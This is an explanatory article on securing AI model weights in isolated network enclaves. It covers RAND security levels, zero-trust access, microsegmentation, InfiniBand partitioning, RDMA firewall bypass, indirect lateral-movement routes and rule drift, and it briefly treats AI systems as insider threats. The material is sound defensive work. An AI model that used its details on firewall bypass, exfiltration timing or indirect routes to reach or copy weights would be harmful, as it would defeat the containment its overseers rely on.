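# Isolated network enclaves for AI model weights inside connected research networks

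## Model weights, network segments and the case for partial isolation

A weight enclave is a restricted part of an AI laboratory's network that holds the trained models and the chips that run them. The rest of the network, called the research network, stays online, and staff and AI agents use it to write code, run tools and reach the internet.

Partial isolation is a compromise between two simpler designs. A laboratory could leave everything connected, in which case a single mistake by someone using a laptop may put an intruder within reach of the models. Or it could disconnect from the internet entirely, which is safer but makes ordinary research slow and awkward.

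### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. A large language model's weights take up terabytes of storage and are kept in ordinary files. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the extra data needed to resume training from that point, and one training run can produce many checkpoints. Models run on accelerators, specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that must load the weights into memory before the model can generate text. A laboratory that wants to protect its weights therefore has to consider the accelerators as well as the storage.

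Anyone who copies a model's weights gets most of what the model can do without having to train it, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. Training a frontier model takes data, know-how and a great deal of money, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture (the layout of the model, which the weights themselves may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

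The owner also loses control over how people use the model. In his talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training the developer put in before release. Nobody can recall the copies either. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case by 2024 in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. According to Thiergart, some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' laptops as late as May 2025.

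### Three layouts for one laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory has only three machines: a researcher's laptop, a code server where the team keeps and builds its software, and a weight store that holds model checkpoints.

On a flat network, any of the three can open a connection to the others and to the internet. The researcher can easily read a paper in the browser, install a software package, fetch the latest code and copy a checkpoint to wherever it is convenient to study. Research on how models compute their answers is often done this way, and RAND observes that popular tools for this research and for debugging give users full access to the weights. An intruder who takes over the laptop can do the same things with the researcher's permissions.

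An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside. Researchers leave their phones and laptops at the door and work in a room on machines with USB ports and wireless links disabled. RAND would let engineers there run any code they like on the weights and look at unlimited output, on the assumption that people cannot carry much information out in their heads or on paper. But the engineers cannot look up an error message online or install a missing package from the internet, and under RAND's strictest rules several people must review and approve anything that leaves. RAND considers this approach promising for the most flexible kinds of research, but costly and hard to scale. It also works poorly for a company that sells access to its models, because customers reach those models over the internet. Air-gapped networks can still be attacked, and RAND includes digital access to them in its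 list of 38 attack methods.

The third layout keeps the laptop and the code server online and puts the weight store and the accelerators behind a boundary with a short list of permitted connections. The researcher writes code as before but sends it across the boundary to run as a job. The accelerators load the weights, run the job and return a result, such as generated text or a test score, while the weights stay behind the boundary.

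How much freedom researchers keep depends on what the laboratory lets across the enclave's boundary. In the narrowest version that RAND describes, ordinary users can only send and receive text. Trusted researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further, by running inputs forward through it and passing error signals back. In a looser version, researchers run arbitrary code next to the weights, and the laboratory limits how much output may leave. Neither version lets anyone browse the raw weights on a laptop, so some research will go more slowly.

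### How an intruder moves, and what gets in the way

An intruder is more likely to compromise the laptop first than the weight store, because the laptop opens email and web pages. The next step is lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same organisation. On the laptop, the intruder might find a saved login for the code server, and on the code server, a password that an automated job uses to fetch checkpoints. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls unauthorised lateral movement one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies. It attributes the problem to defending the outer edge of a network and giving people broad access once they are inside.

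Segmentation means splitting the network into parts and filtering the traffic between them. Suppose the filter in front of the weight store blocks connections from the laptop but allows them from the code server. The intruder can no longer reach the weights directly from the laptop, but can still reach them through the code server. A forbidden route made up of separately permitted connections is called a transitive path, and a filter that checks one connection at a time will not detect it.

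Microsegmentation applies network rules to single machines or small groups of machines and blocks any connection that isn't explicitly allowed. In the version Rose and colleagues describe, a gateway controls access to each resource or small group of related resources. The code server could then send a job to one service inside the enclave but do nothing else there, so it could not list or read the checkpoints.

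Under zero-trust access, being on the office network is not a reason to trust a user or device. Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already present. A policy decision point evaluates each request by the identity behind it, the state of the device and the context, and a policy enforcement point opens or refuses the connection. Permission lasts for one session and applies only to the resource requested. So the researcher's login to the code server would not open the weight store, and a laptop with outdated or altered software could fail the check even with the right password. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 sample systems from commercial products. These systems are good evidence that organisations can buy the parts, but weaker evidence that the parts stop a determined intruder.

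These rules are managed from the control plane, which consists of the systems that create machines, configure them and grant access to them. The data plane carries the actual work. An intruder who captures an administrator's console on the control plane can add a rule that opens the filter in front of the weight store, without having to defeat it. Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised policy administrator, the component that sets up and shuts down connections, could admit devices that the organisation would otherwise refuse. They want control traffic on a logically separate network that ordinary machines cannot reach directly.

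An enclave fits a little awkwardly with zero trust, which aims to guard each resource separately, because it puts one boundary around a group of them. Rose and colleagues use the example of an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted equally. They accept a gateway at the edge of an enclave as one way to build a zero-trust network, chiefly for older systems that cannot have gateways of their own, but they note that such a gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually. A weight enclave seems defensible on these terms if it is small and the machines inside it also check one another's requests.

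An intruder may also behave like the researcher. Rose and colleagues point out that a system that judges each request on its own can miss an attack that stays within the account's permitted role. The attacker may also be an AI system. Thiergart argues that laboratories should treat the AI systems in their data centres as a new type of insider threat.

The central question about the enclave design is whether an internal boundary stops an attacker who is already inside the research network. A flat network has no such boundary, and an air gap leaves the attacker no permitted connection to misuse. An enclave must keep some connections open for researchers, and the attacker may be able to use all of them.

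### RAND's attackers and security levels

The case for partial isolation depends on who the attacker is. RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. The definitions below date from 2024, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces them unchanged. The sizes are rough upper limits for each category.

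| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Size of the operation | Where the weights may sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Mostly in a cloud provider's data centre, with access controls and a log |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | On servers only, never on laptops; researchers may still make copies between servers |
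| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less of everything except access | In a few centrally managed places, behind interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | In physically separate setups with defined connections to the outside |
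| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | On a completely isolated network, or in special tamperproof hardware inside an SL4-type setup |

RAND first includes insiders in its threat model at SL3. It leaves them out at SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 it tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access, and it notes that measures against disloyal employees also work against outsiders who masquerade as employees. For the purpose of these defenses, an intruder on the researcher's laptop is an insider, possibly with much more skill and money than a disgruntled employee.

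A full weight enclave is an SL4 measure. The protected setup can be a single device or a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, RAND treats even the company's own offices as outside it. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 SL4-level attacks a year.

The case for a connected enclave is weaker at SL5. RAND calls for training, and at least the research that touches the weights directly, to take place on a network with no outside connection. The one exception is for models in everyday use, which could run inside sealed devices that answer queries but physically cannot output the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 unattainable at the time. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since drafted requirements for the parts of SL5 that take years to prepare.

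RAND's online guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, gives the same advice about segmentation more briefly. Alongside encryption, access limits and storage on secure servers, it recommends segmenting the systems that process weights and isolating the storage that holds them. RAND's reason is that isolation keeps unauthorised users away and so lowers the risk of theft. This is sensible, but the advice is a checklist item with no estimate of how much the risk falls.

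The levels rest on judgement too. RAND built them from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, and hedged its definitions. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable. The scale is useful for specifying which attacker a laboratory has in mind, but it cannot show that the listed measures would stop that attacker.

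It is hard to know from outside which security level laboratories have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart offered her own estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. That estimate is now a year and a half old.

In their 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the original scale. They rename its levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and add ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. Those insights are mostly on the research network, in code, documents and conversations, or in people's heads, so an enclave can protect the weights perfectly and still leave the insights exposed. The report allows for a laboratory that deliberately chooses this arrangement, with level 4 protection for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

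RAND requires independent security layers from SL3 upwards: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer were completely undermined, and testers must try each one separately. An enclave boundary that relies on the research network's login system, or on the code server correctly reporting which jobs it sends, would fail that test however strict its traffic rules are.

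## Which systems go inside the enclave

A job belongs inside the enclave if it has to load the weights, and outside if it only needs the model's answers. Training and fine-tuning change the weights, inference (running a finished model) reads them for every token the model produces, and interpretability research studies the numbers inside the model while it computes. Writing code, planning experiments, installing packages and using most tools don't require the weights, and these jobs depend most on the internet.

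An AI agent can run partly inside the enclave and partly outside it. The model that chooses the next step needs accelerators with the weights loaded, so it runs inside, but the commands it issues can run on an ordinary machine outside. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, already separates the two in training. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that practises coding tasks in separate virtual machines, behind a proxy that filters their internet traffic, while a different service runs the model. Cursor did this to contain untrusted code and to scale each part independently, but the design also suits an enclave because it shows that a model and its tools don't have to share a machine or even a data centre.

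### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues divide the work the same way in version 0.1 of their draft standard, from March 2026. Their Weight Enclaves hold "covered models", the ones a laboratory decides need SL5 protection, and every system with direct access to those models' weights. Lower-risk models stay outside, as do experiments that AI models write and run themselves, which go into confined machines with few privileges. The draft also suggests that a covered model could write high-level experiment plans inside the enclave for less capable models outside to carry out.

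Only software on an approved list may run inside an enclave. Code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters, and the draft bans interactive coding environments. These rules would probably hinder interpretability researchers most, because they often work by repeatedly changing a line of code and checking the result, and every change would need testing and a new signature.

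Each enclave occupies a single physical facility. A laboratory may build several enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network, and any transfer too large for an enclave's cap on outbound data must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that these rules could make training across several sites infeasible. It leaves some basic questions open, including whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

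The draft loosely calls its enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", although code and queries still cross their boundaries through controlled interfaces. The actual air gap is around the wider SL5 Network, which contains the enclaves and has no external connections. That network can include several data centres and remote offices, joined by encrypted links, but every site has to meet construction rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. Data from outside waits in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening.

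An enclave that follows the draft sits inside a sealed network, so an intruder who gets weights out of the enclave still has to get them off that network. In a connected laboratory, weights taken out of the enclave are already on a network with internet access.

Most of the inner rules still make sense in a connected laboratory. It can sort its workloads in the same way, admit only signed code, keep each enclave in one building and move bulk data between enclaves on encrypted drives. But signed code is a weaker safeguard there, because staff write and review the code on machines connected to the internet, and an intruder who controls those machines may get malicious code signed.

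The enclave does not provide the outer network's other protections, which cover research software and the models' inputs and outputs. In a connected laboratory, that software and data stay largely outside the enclave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest protecting algorithmic insights by limiting the number of places that hold a complete insight, but that is a separate project from building an enclave.

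The draft also does not explain how to serve models to the public. The SL5 Network supports internal use of models and contains no publicly accessible systems. Thiergart's open questions in 2025 included whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. RAND's definition of SL5 requires an isolated network for training, so a connected laboratory could adopt all of the draft's inner rules and still not reach SL5.

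### How large the files are

The size of a model's files affects where a laboratory can keep them and how easily a thief can move them. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte (TB) for each byte used to store a parameter.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard accounting of training memory. The working copy of the weights uses 16-bit numbers, or two bytes per parameter. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, also needs a 32-bit copy of every weight, which is more precise, and two running statistics about the weight's recent changes, called momentum and variance. These three items are called the optimiser state and take four bytes each, or 12 in total. Gradients, the corrections the algorithm calculates at each step, take another two bytes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the resulting total of 16 bytes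 per parameter.

A checkpoint can leave out the gradients. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the system ByteDance uses to save and load models, lists a checkpoint's contents as the weights and optimiser state, which are held on GPUs, and some small items such as the step number and the position in the training data. The checkpoint is then 14 TB, or 12 TB if the laboratory saves only the 32-bit copy of the weights and regenerates the 16-bit copy from it.

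| Contents, for one trillion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to about 4 bits | 0.56 | 0.56 TB |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Optimiser state with 16-bit momentum and variance | 8 | 8 TB |
| Optimiser state, all 32-bit | 12 | 12 TB |
| Full checkpoint: 16-bit weights and 32-bit optimiser state | 14 | 14 TB |
| Memory in use during training, including gradients | 16 | 16 TB |

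Published benchmark figures come close to this. MLCommons, an industry group that runs performance tests, lists the checkpoint of its "1T" model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimiser state. OpenSFS (2026) lists 18 TB for the same test. The "1T" label may be rounded down. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* says the largest model in the newer round has 1.25 trillion parameters, which would take 17.5 TB at 14 bytes each.

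Newer training methods shrink the total. Laboratories can halve the space that momentum and variance take by storing them as 16-bit numbers, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). *M+Adam* (2026) counts eight bytes per parameter for that arrangement, including the 32-bit weights.

A copy made only for running the model does not need the optimiser state and can be far smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its released weights take up only 1.56 TB (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), or about 0.56 bytes per parameter, because it uses a 4-bit number format (hfviewer, *Kimi K3, previewed*, 2026). At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would fit in 0.56 TB. Defences that assume a thief must move 14 TB could therefore be wrong by a factor of 25 if the thief only wants to run the model.

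### One checkpoint from training to archive

An enclave for a full checkpoint of that trillion-parameter model could be narrow, containing only the storage, or broad, also containing all the accelerators that load the weights.

| Stage | What crosses a narrow boundary | What crosses a broad boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Written during training | The full checkpoint, inward | Nothing |
| Reloaded after a failure | The full checkpoint, outward | Nothing |
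| Evaluated | The weights, outward | Test questions inward; answers or scores outward |
| Copied to serving | The weights, outward | The weights, from one enclave to another |
| Archived | Nothing | Nothing, if the archive is inside |

The accelerators write checkpoints so that a run can restart after hardware fails. MLCommons estimated how often they must do so from Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators. Allowing about 20 checkpoints between failures, a cluster of that size would write one every 9.3 minutes. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would write one every minute and a half, or more than 14,000 TB a day. These are projections, but *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, from the storage vendor VAST Data, reports that checkpoints flowed to shared storage at 50 to 200 gigabytes per second across 40 production runs.

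Checkpoints don't stay in storage for long. Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted how often a checkpoint had to be divided differently among GPUs: 1,870 times when a training run resumed, 13,080 when a model moved to another stage of training, and 19,844 for evaluations, which ran on separate machines. Together that is about 190 times a day, and around 95% were for something other than resuming the original run. The platform also trains image and video models, so a laboratory with a few very large language models might see fewer. Even so, weights would have had to cross a boundary around the original training cluster alone many times a day.

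A broad enclave contains the evaluation accelerators, and the test questions are sent to them. For each training step it wants to evaluate, Cursor instead copies the checkpoint from the training cluster to a deployment that may be in another region. Each copy creates another place that needs protection.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, ties training even more closely to inference. One group of accelerators runs the model on the tasks while another updates the weights, and the first group needs the new weights almost immediately. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the training GPUs send updated weights to every inference GPU after every two training steps. These transfers bypass storage, so a boundary around storage alone would not cover them.

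Cursor sends weight updates through a shared cloud storage bucket after every step, and a partner company runs inference in the United States and Europe. Each update contains only the changes, which come to a few gigabytes for the trillion-parameter model. A single update is little use without the weights it modifies, but each inference cluster rebuilds the full model from the chain of updates. Under the SL5 draft, Cursor would have to move this work into one facility or do it very differently.

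Sending less data makes it easier to put training and inference in different places. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) puts the time to update a 30-billion-parameter model over a slow link (0.1 gigabits per second) at almost two and a half hours with a checkpoint-based method and eight minutes with its own sparse updates. But the receiving cluster still ends up with a complete, current copy of the model, so it needs the same protection as the sender.

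When training ends, the laboratory copies the weights to the machines that serve users. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that these machines may include rented accelerators, shared data centres and sites far apart, and that their copies stay unchanged over millions of requests. Each site would need its own enclave. Moving weights on encrypted drives is much less of a burden here than in reinforcement learning, because a finished model moves once per release and the 2 TB version fits on a single drive.

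The last stage is the archive. RAND's online guide recommends secure backups and a central inventory of models in production. An inventory of old checkpoints seems just as important, because even a broad enclave doesn't protect a forgotten copy on an ordinary server. RAND's 2024 report warns of forgotten training checkpoints and of researchers' "temporary" copies that outlast their purpose. Its examples include Uber, where attackers accessed database backups kept in a less secure environment outside production.

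### Storage alone, or storage and accelerators

A narrow enclave is cheaper and disrupts researchers less, but it protects little while a model is in use. If the accelerators are on the research network, a full copy of the weights is also there, in their memory, for as long as training or serving continues. An intruder who controls those machines can copy the weights from memory or read them from storage as a normal job would.

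A narrow boundary can't usefully limit outbound data either. A restarting run needs the whole checkpoint, and thousands of accelerators stand idle until it arrives, so the laboratory will want a fast link. At the 50 to 200 gigabytes per second that VAST Data reports for writing checkpoints, 2 TB would leave in 10 to 40 seconds. If the accelerators are inside, the regular outbound traffic is only text, scores and other results, so the laboratory can cap it tightly.

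Guarding storage alone helps protect models that no machine is running, such as archived checkpoints or a finished model awaiting release. It is a reasonable first step for a laboratory whose weights are still scattered across ordinary servers.

The broad design is also vulnerable because of its size. It may include tens of thousands of accelerators, the software that schedules their jobs and the staff who repair them, and an intruder could get in through any of these. One remedy is to build separate enclaves for training and serving. A serving enclave needs only the compact weights of the models it runs, so an intruder there could not get the optimiser state, older checkpoints or whatever the laboratory is training next. The inference machines used for reinforcement learning would stay with the training cluster because they need new weights every few steps.

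## Controlling traffic between machines

A laboratory has to decide which outside machines may connect to those in the enclave and enforce that decision on every network they share. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists several places where an organisation can enforce such decisions, including network devices, individual machines and the software that runs containers. CISA expects most organisations to combine several of them.

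### One connection attempt

If malicious software on a researcher's laptop tries to connect to the weight store, four sets of rules can apply to its request along the way.

The request first reaches a switch, router or firewall between the laptop's part of the network and the enclave. In a cloud data centre, software may do this job for a virtual network. The device checks the request's source, destination and port (a number that identifies a service on a machine) against its rules. CISA notes that such devices are familiar and work with older systems, but may give little information about which user or application sent the traffic. The devices also filter only traffic that passes through them, so two machines on the same segment may be able to connect directly.

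The request then arrives at the weight server's network card. Some servers use a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that can filter traffic independently of the server. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes a setup in which the DPU looks like an ordinary card to the server. The server can't access the DPU's management controls, so an intruder who takes over the server can't change the card's rules. In the setup described in NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, the DPU also keeps a machine off customer networks whenever its configuration is missing or unknown.

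A host firewall is part of the server's operating system and can apply different rules to different programs. According to CISA, software on the machine itself links better to identities and applications. But someone has to install and maintain the firewall on every server, and an intruder with administrator rights there can usually turn it off.

The weight service may run in a container, a package that holds an application and the software it needs. The orchestration system, which starts containers and moves them between machines, can restrict which containers communicate. Some laboratories may add a service mesh, a layer of small proxies that check each service's identity. CISA warns that these tools can be specific to one orchestration system.

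The laptop's request should fail at all four points. The overlap is useful because administrators will sometimes forget a rule or get one wrong. But a legitimate job has to pass every check, so the laboratory must keep four sets of rules consistent.

### Writing and testing the rules

Microsegmentation depends on a default-deny policy, so administrators write entries only for the connections they permit. One entry might let the inference service read from the checkpoint service on a single port. A laptop can't connect if no entry allows it. Forgetting an entry usually breaks a job, whereas an omission under an allow-by-default policy may leave an open route to the weights.

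Older rules identify machines by network address. That works badly in a cluster that constantly starts and stops jobs, because an address used by an approved inference service in the morning may belong to somebody's experiment by the afternoon. CISA recommends rules that also use the kind of information used for zero-trust access, such as identity and device health. For software, a common approach is workload identity, in which a trusted system issues each running program a short-lived certificate and the receiving service checks it before accepting a connection. The program then keeps its permission when it moves to another machine.

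Intruders can steal certificates and logins, so it is still worth checking where a request comes from. *Risk Report* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a control that rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. This stops a thief from using a stolen credential on their own computers, but not from using it on a compromised machine inside an approved location.

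CISA divides building a policy into four phases: choose what to protect, identify what it depends on, select the rules, and test and deploy them. For the second phase, an organisation can record existing traffic to get an initial list of dependencies. The US National Security Agency's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) similarly starts with a map of data flows, which staff draw up mostly by hand and later keep accurate with automation.

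Recorded traffic is a good first draft of the policy, but somebody who understands the work has to go through the list and justify each connection. A month of records may miss a backup system that the laboratory uses only after a serious failure. It may also include connections that the enclave is meant to stop, such as those made by a researcher copying checkpoints to a workstation or by an intruder who is already inside.

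Before enforcing the rules, an organisation can run them in a permissive mode, which flags violations without blocking them. One organisation that CISA worked with refined its rules this way and tested each change with a pilot group of users. However, the boundary provides no protection during this period, and a laboratory may prolong it for fear that a wrong rule will interrupt an expensive training run. A deadline for enforcement and a quick way to reverse a bad change, which CISA also recommends considering, would help prevent this delay.

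CISA acknowledges that small segments limit lateral movement but take more effort to create and maintain. In a weight enclave, the accelerators in one training job have to exchange data constantly, so separating them would achieve little. The laboratory should spend most of its effort on controlling the few connections that cross the enclave's boundary and on separating jobs and services that have no reason to communicate.

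### High-speed networks that bypass the host firewall

An accelerator cluster has several networks. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a design with two of them. Traffic between accelerators uses InfiniBand, a fast networking technology common in supercomputers and AI data centres. An Ethernet network has separate segments for storage, ordinary management and emergency hardware management. Many clusters also use NVLink, which connects accelerators directly to one another. NVIDIA isolates Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink with different mechanisms, and operators configure and check each one separately. Ethernet rules therefore don't restrict traffic on the other two.

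The fast networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory through their network cards. According to Oracle, which rents out accelerator clusters, this includes the memory on the accelerators, where the weights sit while a model is running. RDMA is fast because it bypasses the operating system and the main processor. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that it therefore also bypasses all of the operating system's security features and access controls. These include the host firewall, which can't block or record RDMA traffic.

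RDMA can also run over Ethernet, as RoCE. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) explains that RoCE's current version wraps its data in ordinary internet packets, so switches and DPUs can still filter it by address. But RDMA has no built-in encryption, and *RoCE BALBOA* cites earlier work showing that attackers can easily hijack existing connections because RDMA's own protections are weak. RDMA links can exceed 100 gigabits per second, which is fast enough to transfer the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model in under three minutes.

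InfiniBand has its own form of segmentation, called partitioning. According to NVIDIA, every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks a machine as a full or limited member. The receiving network card discards the packet unless the partition matches an entry in its table and at least one of the two machines is a full member. Administrators can make the nearest switch run the same check. Limited members can't communicate with each other, which would suit a group of serving machines that load weights from one store but otherwise work alone. Training accelerators need full membership because they exchange data with one another.

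A central program called the subnet manager fills in these tables, and machines can't choose their own partitions. This is an advantage over a host firewall, because an intruder with full control of a server still can't move it into another partition by changing the server's settings. But a compromised network card could report a false hardware identifier to the subnet manager. NVIDIA suggests a fixed file listing which device belongs on each switch port, so the manager can check what the cards report.

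Partition keys are access tokens and do not encrypt anything, as NVIDIA's security guide explains. NVIDIA's announcement of new security settings describes customers on a shared network as "cryptographically and logically separated", but the guide is more convincing because it describes the mechanism, which only compares numbers. Partitioning can keep a research machine from exchanging packets with the weight store, but it doesn't hide the data from somebody who has tapped a cable or taken over a switch. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require encryption on the links between accelerators in their SL5 draft.

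*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes two of the stronger controls that researchers have built for RDMA. Bedrock uses programmable switches to forward packets only between registered parties, and checks on each machine which program is using the connection. The other, sRDMA, encrypts the traffic with a key that the two parties exchange when they connect.

The default settings may be a bigger problem than the limits of the technology. NVIDIA's practical guidelines say that its management software makes machines full members of a shared default partition unless an administrator changes the setting. Oracle's documentation for one of its database systems says that all customer domains use the same key unless someone sets up custom partitions. NVIDIA says that InfiniBand's security features remain "underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. A laboratory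 could easily have strict rules on Ethernet but a flat network between its accelerators.

The safest arrangement is to give the enclave its own InfiniBand network, with no research machines attached. This fits the SL5 draft, which describes enclaves as separate physical and logical domains, but the laboratory could no longer lend idle enclave accelerators to ordinary experiments without moving cables or changing partitions.

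### Finding indirect routes

*Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes microsegmentation as a way of reducing "unnecessary reachability". A laboratory can measure reachability by drawing its network as a directed graph, in which each machine is a point and each arrow runs from a machine that may open a connection to the machine that receives it.

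A small laboratory might have seven points on its network: a laptop, a code server, a job queue, a results server, a monitoring server, a group of accelerators and a weight store. The accelerators and the weight store are inside the enclave. The accelerators collect jobs from the queue, load weights and send out results. The monitoring server connects to the accelerators to read their temperatures, and a researcher views the readings on the laptop.

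| Starting point | Permitted connections | Everything it can reach | After removing the arrow from monitoring to accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Code server, results server, monitoring server | All six other points | Code server, results server, monitoring server, job queue |
| Code server | Job queue | Job queue | Job queue |
| Monitoring server | Accelerators | Accelerators, weight store, job queue, results server | Nothing |
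| Accelerators | Job queue, results server, weight store | Job queue, results server, weight store | Job queue, results server, weight store |
| Job queue, results server or weight store | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The laptop is not allowed to connect to the weight store, and a test of that connection would fail. But an intruder could go from the laptop to the monitoring server, then to the accelerators, and then to the weight store. The people who approved these three connections may never have considered them together.

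Without the arrow from the monitoring server to the accelerators, the laptop can reach four points instead of six, and both of the points it loses are inside the enclave. Across the whole network, the number of pairs in which one point can reach another falls from 14 to 8. The laboratory can keep its temperature readings by reversing the arrow, so that the accelerators send them to the monitoring server, and the laptop can still reach only four points.

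Blocking the laptop from the monitoring server would also break this route, but it is a worse choice. The researcher would lose access to the readings, and an intruder who got into the monitoring server another way, such as through a malicious software update, could still reach the weights.

A simple program can do this calculation. It starts with the laptop, adds every machine the laptop can connect to, then adds every machine those can connect to, and continues until it finds no new ones. The permitted connections can also be written as an adjacency matrix, *M*, a grid of ones and zeros in which a one marks a permitted connection. Each entry in *M*ᵏ (the product of *k* copies of *M*) gives the number of routes between two machines that use exactly *k* connections. For the laptop and the weight store, that number is 0 when *k* is 1 or 2, and 1 when *k* is 3.

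The graph must also include the fast networks. If the code server shared an unpartitioned InfiniBand network with the enclave, the graph would need arrows from the code server to the accelerators and the weight store. The laptop could then reach the weights in two steps, even after the correction to the monitoring system.

An arrow shows only that a connection is possible. The graph can overstate the danger, because an intruder still has to take over each machine along the route. It can also understate the danger, because data and instructions may travel against the arrows. In the corrected network, nothing outside the enclave can open a connection to the accelerators, but the accelerators fetch jobs from the queue and run them. A malicious job could get in that way, and no change to the arrows would prevent it without also stopping legitimate research. The laboratory has to check the jobs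 and limit what they can send out.

In 2013, criminals reached the payment systems of the American retailer Target indirectly and stole details of about 40 million cards. NSA recounts that they first stole the login of a heating and ventilation contractor, which had access to Target's network to monitor energy use and temperatures. The contractor needed that access, but its work didn't require a route to the payment systems.

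### How good rules go bad

Even well-designed rules become less accurate as the laboratory changes. An engineer may open a temporary connection to rescue a failing training run and forget to close it. A team may turn an old test server into a shared tool without reviewing its permissions. CISA says changes in applications, infrastructure and attackers' methods may require new rules, and it recommends testing the rules whenever an organisation deploys new software. Neither CISA nor NSA estimates how quickly rules become outdated.

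Operators can detect the problem by comparing the network's actual settings with the intended ones. NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* describes a monitor that does this every 60 seconds by default. It adds machines that are missing from a partition, removes those that shouldn't be there and counts both kinds of error. NVIDIA tells operators to investigate immediately if any machine appears in an unexpected partition.

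The monitor helps correct mistakes but may be too slow to stop a theft. The most compact version of a trillion-parameter model is 0.56 TB, which would take about 45 seconds to copy at 100 gigabits per second. The monitor also can't detect malicious intent. If an administrator officially assigns a research machine to the enclave's partition, the monitor will carry out the change.

A laboratory can also test its traffic controls by attempting forbidden connections. Every hour, a test program on the research network could try to reach the weight store and raise an alarm if it succeeds. A second program, on a machine that has permission, should make the same connection to confirm that the store is running, because the first program's attempt would also fail if the store were down. The laboratory needs separate tests for Ethernet and InfiniBand.

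These tests can miss indirect routes. If an engineer restored the monitoring server's connection to the accelerators, the laptop's attempt to reach the weight store would still fail. The laboratory should recalculate the graph before every rule change and reject any change that creates a route from the research network to the weights. NSA places similar work at the most advanced level of its guidance, where organisations test which paths an intruder could use to move between segments and then restrict those paths.

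### Who can change the rules

Many organisations now manage their networks from a central controller, an approach called software-defined networking. An administrator changes a policy once and the controller updates all the switches and routers. NSA's *Managing Risk from Software Defined Networking Controllers* (2023) warns that the controller could become a high-priority target. An attacker or a careless employee could use the controller's programming interface to disable security controls or open segments that the organisation had closed.

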